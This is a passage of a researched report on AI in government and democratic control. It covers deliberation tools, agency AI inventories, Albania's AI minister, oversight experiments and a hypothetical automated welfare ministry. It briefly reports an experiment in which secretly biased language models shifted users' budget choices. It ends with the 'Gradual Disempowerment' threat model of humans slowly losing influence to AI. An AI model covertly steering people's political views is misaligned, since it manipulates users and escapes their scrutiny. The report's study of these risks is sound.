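| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower the age to 16 |
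| One | Lower it for local elections only | Lower the age to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

The compromise beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one person likes it best. Another rule would give a different result, so whoever picks the rule has some power over the outcome. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could choose a rule that gives minorities more influence.

Participants preferred an AI system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead was modest, but the system took seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

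*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports several objections from 2025. Volpe argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of free discussion, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such tools encourage depoliticisation. Mouffe would presumably agree, since a statement that nobody strongly dislikes may hide the choice voters ought to face. The objection matters less if a group uses the statement to find out where it disagrees and then votes.

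None of these experiments could pass the test, because no official had promised to act on the results. Taiwan came closer in 2015, when its government consulted the public about the taxi company Uber through Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on short statements. The government drew on the points of agreement when it wrote new rules for drivers and insurance. But it had already been fining Uber for operating without a licence, and the public mostly agreed with officials that the company needed regulating.

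Newer systems try to save participants' time as well as the mediator's. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would let millions take part in name, but a person who never reads what her representative agreed to has no way of checking the decision she delegated. Many people may also refuse to join. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. They judged only descriptions of what AI would do, so experience might change their minds.

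In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the field and found many small, unconnected projects and little democratic renewal so far. A better trial would give an AI-assisted assembly a fixed share of a city's budget, as Porto Alegre gave its residents, and commit the council in advance to spending it as the assembly decides.

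## Records of automated systems already used in government

Computers already decide millions of routine tax and benefit cases, and officials use language models to draft letters, summaries and regulations. Governments have published lists of thousands of such systems. These lists seldom show whether a person still makes the decision, so a few well-documented cases provide better evidence about control.

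### From the counter to the design team

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers moved discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, from one group of officials to another. One of its examples is the Dutch student grant system.

Before the mid-1960s, an official deciding on a student grant would estimate a shopkeeper's income if his accounts were poor, and might give his daughter less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, a computer calculated the grant and an official pressed a button to accept the result. After a new law in 1986, staff only typed in the form, and a person judged the case only if the applicant objected. In the system the agency was building around 2000, applicants would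 enter their own details and the computer could fetch income data from the tax office.

By then the system's designers had much of the discretion. They chose how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. They also turned the rules on students' travel expenses into code, using an interpretation that an administrative court rejected.

It is unclear whether citizens lost control in this process. Nobody had elected the official who counted a car against a student, and parliament had never approved the rule he applied. The 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail, so automation may have brought grants closer to what parliament had voted for. But a designer's misreading of the law affects every applicant at once, and few people know who the designer is.

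Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would extend to work such as teaching or nursing. A later study, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), reports that a computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, such as cases flagged for possible fraud. Other agencies use the income figure set by the tax computer, so one error can affect several benefits.

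### What the inventories count

The Office of Management and Budget, part of the US president's office, requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Estimates of the growth differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105 per cent, from 1,757 entries in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent, which fits the higher 2024 total of 2,133 in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Part of the rise is due to changes in reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425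 mainly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the total rose by about half.

NASA's entries also made science the most common category, ahead of administration, IT, law enforcement and health. Brookings counts 170 law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice and 166 medical uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Social Security Administration has 17 uses that support its services and benefits processing.

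British public bodies publish a record for each tool covered by the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Data in government blog's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and the later *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports 125. The British rules cover only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public, whereas American agencies also list back-office software, so the totals do not show that the American government automates nearly thirty times as much.

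Neither the United States nor Britain publishes a figure for how many government systems make decisions without a person. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions agencies must answer, including what the system produces and, for the riskiest uses, whether people can appeal. None of them covers whether an official makes the final decision. British bodies describe human review in their own words, so the descriptions are informative about individual tools but hard to combine into a total. A count of systems would also be a poor guide to the number of decisions, since the Dutch tax computer would count as one system even though it decides nearly 10 million returns a year.

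### What the inventories leave out

The American list leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. According to Brookings, it also leaves out AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up in 2025 to cut spending. British public bodies may withhold details if publishing them would harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people cheat the system.

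Agencies classed 445 of the American uses as "high-impact", which obliges them to report on testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for over 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in operation. A use counts as high-impact only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies decided that 110 uses first presumed to be high-impact were not, often because their output did not meet this test. Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded systems for this reason, while Customs and Border Protection kept similar ones in the category.

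The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision at all. Her criterion would also cover more of the uses that matter. For example, software that ranks thousands of tips for investigators affects who comes under suspicion, even if an agent makes every final decision.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively unless they are high-impact. These include sorting incoming email, summarising long reports and writing first drafts. Together, these uses can determine what a senior official reads and signs, even though each seems harmless.

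### An AI minister and an AI party leader

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. It had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get documents. Rama said decisions on public tenders would pass to Diella step by step and become free of corruption.

Legally, the power stayed with Rama, because a presidential decree made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built Diella with Microsoft, using a language model from OpenAI. At the launch, the government did not explain what human oversight Diella would have. In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging at the agency. They have not been convicted, but the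 case illustrates the weakness of Rama's argument, since the people who write the software's criteria and enter the bids can be bribed even if the software can't.

Diella's title is poor evidence that a machine governs anything. Better evidence would be a published list of tenders in which the system rejected officials' preferred bidder and its choice stood.

The Japanese party Path to Rebirth gave AI a higher title but less power. The party won no seats in the 2025 Tokyo assembly and upper house elections, and its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, stepped down. That September his successor, a 25-year-old doctoral student named Koki Okumura, announced that AI would lead the party and he would assist it. The AI was to help distribute resources among members without directing their political activities, but the party had not decided how. The appointment was mainly symbolic, since a party without seats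 had little power to hand over. Both appointments gave AI a ceremonial role, which Bagehot would have called "dignified", and left the working, or "efficient", role to people.

### American agencies after staff cuts

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing and produce a draft in about 20 minutes. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, the staff best able to notice when a fluent draft misstates the law. Most federal rules must still go out for public comment, so companies and citizens would have a chance to find mistakes that officials missed.

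In 2025 a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. According to ProPublica, the model read only roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. It flagged over 2,000 contracts. The department said staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything, but outsiders could not tell how thoroughly.

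Automation can also strengthen elected politicians against their own officials. FedScoop describes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, a federal welfare agency, that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. No political appointee could read all those documents. Like the dismissal of regulators, such tools increase the president's control over the bureaucracy, which is not the same as popular control.

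### The Allegheny child-welfare score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When someone calls the hotline, a model uses county records on the family to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener then decides whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

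In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) lists Allegheny County's child welfare score among systems still in use. He argues that a reviewer at the end of the process cannot ensure accountability, because others have already chosen what the system should aim for. The Allegheny score illustrates this because it predicts what the county will do to a family, which may differ from how much danger the child is in.

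The county's records nevertheless suggest that screeners use their own judgment. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones. They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history. A minister who receives only a finished draft lacks this independent information.

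### The verification gap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) builds a theory on this difference. In it, a ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but the power to govern moves to whoever selects the information and writes the drafts. Niu uses the term "verification gap" for the distance between what a decision-maker signs and what she can check.

The theory comes from imperial China. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep power for himself, but no one person could read all the documents that arrived, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each. Later emperors could write a different answer in red ink, but approving the proposed one was much easier. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs gained power by controlling which reports the emperor saw first. Niu compares the secretaries to language models that write drafts, and the eunuchs to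 search software that picks the documents a model uses.

Suppose a minister signs 200 drafts a week and 5 per cent of them, or 10, depart from what she wants. If she checks 10 drafts at random, the number of departures she can expect to find is

10 × (10/200) = 0.5

She finds no departures in about 59 per cent of weeks. She would have to read about 40 drafts to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 100 to find half of the departures on average.

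But random checks are more useful for judging the drafter than for catching individual errors. After 50 weeks the minister has read 500 drafts and found about 25 departures, so she can estimate the error rate at roughly 5 per cent, give or take 2 points. She can then replace the system or demand changes, though about 475 others have already gone out under her name. This assumes that she recognises a departure when she reads one, and if the system left out an important report, the draft may not show it.

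The gap existed long before AI, because officials have always drafted what ministers sign. AI could widen it by producing more drafts than staff can read, or narrow it if a second system checks them. Experiments could test whether reviewers notice errors. Niu cites the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The other side discovered the mistake when it looked for the cases and could not find them. Few of the drafts a minister signs have an opponent with the same motive to check them.

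### Why recorded incidents are a weak measure

Niu also tests whether digital administration makes failures less visible, using data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which is based on public reports, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the country's score for online public services in the previous year, from a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1.

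When a country's score on the UN index rose by 0.1, its chance of having a recorded incident fell by about 10 percentage points. The result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model gives a clearer result but uses only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than their number suggests.

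A bigger problem is that the database includes only incidents that somebody reports publicly, so an empty year may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed. Niu acknowledges that a government that prevents failures and one that hides them would look the same. The database also covers private companies' products, such as driverless cars and chatbots, whose failures have little to do with how well a government runs its own services.

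Niu supports the less reassuring reading with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Its software averaged a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights, so someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. But the failure soon became public. The national ombudsman criticised the scheme in April 2017, and a Senate committee called for its suspension that June. The government kept using averages as sufficient proof of debt until November 2019. This was a failure of accountability more than of visibility, because citizens had plenty of information and still could not make ministers stop.

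### Who can inspect, change or withdraw a system

Governments buy much of this software. Contractors helped to develop 72 per cent of the American systems in full operation whose origin is known, according to Brookings. Agencies do not always understand the software they buy. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reports that, according to the 2024 inventories, two agencies had no documentation on the quality of the data behind algorithms that scan travellers' bodies for threats.

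Allegheny County owned its child-welfare model and published descriptions of how it works, so outside researchers could find its faults. Illinois used a private company's model and could not examine its workings in the same way. Even so, the state was able to drop the model in 2017, after it failed to flag children who later died.

An automated system is harder to withdraw once the agency has lost the staff who used to do the work. The earlier test for delegated power was whether politicians can take it back without the holder's consent. Here, a new government must also be able to switch the system off and still pay benefits on time. American agencies are not well prepared for this, since by Brookings' count they advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

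Suppliers can also change or retire a model, or restrict its use. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic became the first American company that the Pentagon labelled a "supply chain risk", after a dispute partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute, in which voters had no direct say over either side's terms, shows that a supplier may resist what an elected government wants and that the government can retaliate.

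Niu proposes a way to inspect a system without access to the company's model. For important decisions, the system would keep a list of the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each. A reviewer could then see, for example, whether it regularly left out court rulings against the government. Agencies could require this in their contracts, but they would also need staff with time to read the lists.

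## Experiments on citizens and officials facing automated decisions

Government records rarely show how people would have reacted to the same decision if a person, rather than software, had made or recommended it. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same case and varying who decides or who advises. Citizens in these experiments mostly want people to keep the final say, and officials who have it do not simply copy the software. But most of the experiments involve a single decision in an imaginary case, so they provide little evidence about years of routine use.

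### An EU budget set by politicians, by AI or by both

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel to read about how the European Union might divide its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read that EU politicians made the decision, another that an AI system made it alone, and another that politicians passed a budget suggested by the system. Starke and Lünich wrote that the AI would use all available data to reach the best result, but did not define "best".

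Participants then rated three kinds of legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Input legitimacy was whether people like them could influence the decision, and throughput legitimacy was whether the process was fair and appropriate. Output legitimacy had two parts, whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether participants accepted it. The table shows how far the ratings differed from those of the group that read about politicians alone.

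| Rating | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can influence the decision (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| The budget will achieve its goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| I accept the decision (output) | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites this study as evidence that people consider fully automated decisions illegitimate. In the last row, the budget was identical in all three groups, but people liked it less when AI had decided alone, so they evidently cared about more than the result.

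The mixed arrangement did much better. Participants thought it gave citizens less influence, but they rated its fairness and its results about as highly as those of politicians alone. This finding fits post-democracy theory best. Participants read only that politicians passed the AI's budget, not whether politicians ever changed it, so a parliament that approved every automated draft without reading it might keep most of its legitimacy, as Bagehot would have expected of a dignified institution.

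The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 59 per cent had a university-level education, so they were not representative of Germany or the EU. They also answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released, when few people had used an AI system that could discuss a budget.

### Polls on giving AI political power

Poll results on using AI in government depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University found that 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (Bischof 2019) presented this as a quarter of people preferring AI to politicians, which is a stronger claim. Two years later the same centre asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, and 51 per cent of Europeans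 approved. The two questions were too different for the results to show that opinion had changed.

In a more recent American survey, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked likely voters under 40 about a more drastic proposal, which would take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. Of those surveyed, 41 per cent supported the proposal (21 per cent strongly) and 49 per cent opposed it (35 per cent strongly).

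Other American polls suggest less enthusiasm. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 26 per cent were positive about AI and 46 per cent negative. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, but that they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them.

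Large international polls usually ask about AI in general. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that in the median country 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. An older survey of 142 countries, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, asked specifically about AI making decisions. Business and government executives were the most enthusiastic, at 47 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers. If that gap persists, the people who choose these systems will view them more favourably than many of the people affected by them.

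Few voters have backed AI in real elections. In 2018 a candidate who promised to run Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, with AI won about 4,000 votes. In 2022 the "AI mayor" received 516, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). In Britain, a candidate called AI Steve won 179 votes in the 2024 general election. Candidates without a party or much money usually lose, so we can't infer from these results how many people rejected the idea of AI itself.

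### Liking the result and giving up the decision

A taxpayer can be delighted that an automated tax office sent her refund in two days without agreeing that nobody may correct its mistakes or switch it off. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws a similar distinction when it argues that AI should not replace voting. It traces political legitimacy to informed consent, which a government does not obtain merely by matching people's preferences or producing good results.

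Many people seem willing to share power with AI as long as humans have most of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which over 60 per cent of participants would approve of AI having a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. Similarly, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 81 per cent of Americans would want AI and a human to read their medical scans together, even if the AI was more accurate.

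Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested approval and control separately in a British survey experiment. They treat the public as a principal that has delegated work to AI as its agent. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, run either by people or with AI. Some versions described only the gains in efficiency. Others highlighted one of three risks: that officials could not understand the system's decisions, could not do without the system, or had no good way to challenge it.

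When participants read only about the gains, they trusted government more but felt that citizens had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when they read about the risks. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success" because early benefits can hide growing dependence.

The first result supports the idea that people may accept a loss of control if services work. The second counts against it, because the acceptance disappeared once the loss was pointed out. But a welfare office staffed entirely by people would also lose trust if it allowed no appeals, so some of the reaction may have had little to do with AI.

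In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) presented 181 people with decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other participants' personal experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, regarded the decisions as more legitimate than the others did, although the display gave them no influence over the decisions. This could help a democracy, which relies on losers accepting defeat. But a government could also use such a display to win acceptance for decisions that citizens never had a chance to affect, so a rise in perceived legitimacy is not evidence of popular control.

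### Whether distrust of politicians helps AI

Dissatisfaction with politicians is not enough to make people welcome decisions by AI. Starke and Lünich's participants gave the existing process only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence, but they rated AI even lower.

Suspicion of corruption or prejudice seems to have more effect. Noah Castelo (2024), in *Perceived Corruption Reduces Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to replace human decision-makers with algorithms if they thought the humans were corrupt. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably when the local police force had few Black officers. Albania's prime minister appealed to suspicion of corruption when he appointed an AI minister for public tenders.

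These findings are compatible if people have different complaints in mind. A camera may well treat drivers more equally than a prejudiced officer does. Someone who complains that politicians never listen has less reason to expect software to help.

### Whether officials follow algorithmic advice

Officials can misuse a computer's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is relying on it too much, either by following wrong advice or by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is ignoring advice that is better than one's own judgment. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study of Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners, found that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, and that being accountable to others reduces it.

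Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran experiments in the Netherlands about whether a school should keep a teacher. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The later experiments also varied whether the teacher's name suggested an ethnic minority background, to test for selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype.

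| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a minority teacher, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to bias. However, the experiment had no group of officials from before the scandal, so civil servants may always behave differently from the public.

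A finding of no automation bias does not show that people reject bad advice from algorithms. If 60 per cent of participants follow a bad prediction from an algorithm and 60 per cent follow the same prediction from an expert, the experiment finds no automation bias, though most people have made the wrong choice. Small differences could also go undetected. If participants are split evenly between the two sources and about half follow the advice, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 8 percentage points with 605 people and about 5 with 1,345.

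Dutch police officers also used their own judgment in an experiment with a mock predictive-policing system. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, they followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation made no difference. Officers who decide this way may catch the software's mistakes, but they will rarely use it to correct their own.

Results like these cast some doubt on the theory that officials' final say becomes a formality. They suggest that officials keep much of the power instead of losing it to the people who design the system. This does not necessarily benefit citizens, who did not elect those officials either. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same risk score.

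### Green's review of oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who does very little. Others allow officials to depart from an algorithm's advice, or require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people generally cannot recognise bad advice and override only that, as these policies require. He also argues that because the policies give the impression that somebody is in charge, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility. Ford School (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

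An experiment by Green and Yiling Chen shows another way advice can affect people who are free to reject it. They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk estimates made more accurate predictions, but they also gave risk more weight in their decisions. In the loan task, this change reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent, although nobody had proposed or voted for a more cautious lending policy.

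Green wants agencies to justify any algorithm before they use it and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Policymakers have mostly chosen the simpler remedy of requiring human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI. A weakness of Green's proposal is that few citizens will follow a technical review of a benefits system, while its suppliers certainly will. Even without public attention, though, the demand for evidence would rule out many weak forms of oversight.

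### Experiments with language models

Most of this research used systems that produce a score or a short recommendation. A language model can also supply the justification and write the final text, which gives an official less reason to form her own opinion. Few experiments have tested officials with language models, so the best evidence comes from other groups.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had about 300 Americans imagine being a mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. The participants could discuss the choice with a language model, which the researchers had secretly given a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no bias. People shifted their budgets toward the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their party loyalties. Unlike the Dutch police officers, they did not accept only the advice that matched their existing beliefs, perhaps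 because most had no settled view on how to divide a city budget.

Professional experience does not always protect people from being misled by automated advice. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would probably get it wrong. About 84 per cent of those working without the model found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used it. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but people may check a more reliable model less carefully. In another experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a better AI system put in less effort and assessed job applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

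### One decision and years of routine

An official who approves thousands of correct recommendations may stop looking for errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow with repeated use, an effect their experiments could not detect. Research on visual search gives this worry some support. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. In many experiments on automated advice, the advice is wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate, so participants have more reason to be suspicious than most officials do.

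Using software for a long time does not always make officials defer to it, however. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, and Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the scores changed their bail decisions at first but that the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Judges have strong professional independence and may have decided such cases for years before using the scores. An official hired to approve software's drafts would have neither that independence nor that experience.

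Agencies could test how well their staff catch errors by adding a few draft decisions with known errors to the ordinary workload, then removing them before they take effect. If staff caught 60 per cent of the errors in the first month and 20 per cent a year later, their approval would have become largely a formality. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

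## What the theories predict if decisions pass to automated systems

Most theories of post-democracy predate software that can draft a regulation, and few of the theorists wrote about AI. Applying all the theories to the same hypothetical case shows where they disagree and what evidence could decide between them.

### Ten years in an imagined ministry

Suppose a welfare ministry receives 100,000 benefit claims a month. For three years it uses an AI system to draft rules and guidance, which the minister signs. For the next three, the system also chooses which claims staff investigate and which groups they help first. By the tenth year it decides nearly every claim, and the ministry has 300 caseworkers, down from 2,000. One company supplies the system. Claimants get an answer in two days instead of six weeks. Elections take place on time, the minister answers questions in parliament, and she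 is still legally in charge.

| Theory | How control would move | What should happen | Sign to watch for | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagehot | People obey the minister out of habit while others govern in her name | She signs almost everything, and the public still trusts her office | The share of drafts she changes on a point of substance | Ministers often rewrite important drafts, and decisions on claims change as a result |
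| Wolin | State and company run the service together and treat citizens as customers | Claimants stop appealing and organising | Appeals fall although independent audits find as many errors as before | Claimants organise and change a rule that ministry and supplier wanted to keep |
| Crouch | The ministry needs the supplier, which gains access to the people who write the rules | Rules and contracts come to suit the supplier | Renewals without competition, and staff who move between the two | The ministry repeatedly imposes terms that the supplier fought |
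| Cartel parties | Every main party expects to run the system one day and wants to avoid blame for it | None of them campaigns on it | Most voters want a change that no main party offers | A main party promises the change, wins and carries it out |
| Delegation | The system's operators know more about it than the minister does | She keeps control only if she can check the work and take it back | The time needed to process a month's claims without the system | Ministries that can do both lose control as often as those that can do neither |
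| Mobile capital | AI companies can withdraw their products or invest elsewhere | The government drops taxes and rules that they dislike | Ministers give way after a threat to leave | Governments keep such rules and the companies stay |
| Populist backlash | Claimants find no official to argue with and no main party that objects | They vote for a party that attacks the system and the elite behind it | Populist gains in the places that got the system first | Gains are no larger there than where caseworkers still decide |

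Wolin's theory predicts that people will stay quiet, while the populist theory predicts that they will revolt. The ministry could test the two theories by introducing the system first in randomly chosen regions. If benefit levels stayed the same everywhere, extra populist votes in those regions could not be a reaction to lower payments. The studies of Chinese imports and British austerity could not separate the effects of lost income from those of lost control in this way.

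*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar welfare system in which both reactions occur. Officials close ranks to defend their procedures, some claimants give up, and others demand that the government abolish the system. The paper compares this system to SyRI, software that the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud. But citizens stopped SyRI through an existing institution, without a populist government. Campaign groups sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

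The SyRI case is also a problem for *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which argues that democracy cannot hold autonomous AI to account because fair elections are compatible with great inequality of power. Crouch and Wolin would accept the premise about elections, but the conclusion is too sweeping if one lawsuit can shut down a national system. SyRI was, however, far simpler than the software in the imagined ministry.

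In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) uses "capacity dissolution" for a condition in which the work stays good but people lose the ability to explain, contest, refuse or revise it. This could happen in a ministry even if its automated system never made a mistake. A claimant might receive a letter that applies the rules correctly and find nobody who knows why the rules count her grandmother's savings. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Parliament could check for the problem by asking officials to justify a sample of rules without the system's help.

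### An AI system and a central bank as delegates

Democracies already leave some major decisions to people whom voters cannot dismiss. *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that independent central banks should not be treated as inherently suspect, because many countries chose them in good faith. If that is right, handing decisions to an AI system is not inherently undemocratic either, and the terms of the handover matter more.

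| | Central bank | The ministry's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Short and public, such as stable prices, with results that anyone can check | Several aims that conflict, such as speed, accuracy and low cost, which designers weigh against each other |
| Named office-holders | A governor and a committee | The minister in law, and in practice designers whom few people could name |
| Published reasons | Minutes, forecasts and hearings | A written explanation for each claim, which may not describe how the system reached its result |
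| Removal | Difficult on purpose, though terms expire | Easy in law, because the minister can end the contract |
| Taking the work back | Parliament could give interest rates to a small team at the finance ministry | Possible only with enough trained caseworkers |

The case for shielding interest rates from elections does not extend to welfare, because people who vote for a more generous government expect it to pay more generous benefits. Benefits also redistribute money, and Tucker's conditions for legitimate delegation reserve redistribution for legislators. However, the AI system is easier to control than a central bank governor in one respect, because the ministry can run a new version on last year's claims and see who would gain or lose before adopting it.

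The power to end the contract is much harder to use when so few caseworkers remain. If each handles 50 claims a month, the remaining 300 can deal with 15,000 of the 100,000 that arrive each month. Suppose the ministry switches the system off and adds 200 trained caseworkers every month. The backlog grows for nine months and reaches 405,000 claims. If the ministry had kept 1,000 caseworkers, the backlog would peak at 150,000 after five months. A minister who inherits the smaller staff can legally withdraw the system, but few would risk leaving hundreds of thousands of people without money.

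Wuttke and colleagues note that by the time automation has become this hard to reverse, the public may want something different from the system. Measures of what a new government can reverse could therefore include the number of staff able to do the work by hand.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

A minister with enough caseworkers to take work back from automated systems might still not want to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve citizens largely because they need them, and that AI could remove that need. The paper uses its title term for a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without machines suddenly seizing power.

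They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, as when they vote or boycott a company. The other is a side effect of the institutions' dependence on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more. In the case of the state, it has three parts:

- Taxes. A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive.
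- Labour. Police officers, soldiers and clerks can refuse an order, and a government cannot mistreat the population they come from too badly.
- Compliance. Most people obey the law and pay their taxes without force, and the possibility of mass protest makes rulers cautious.

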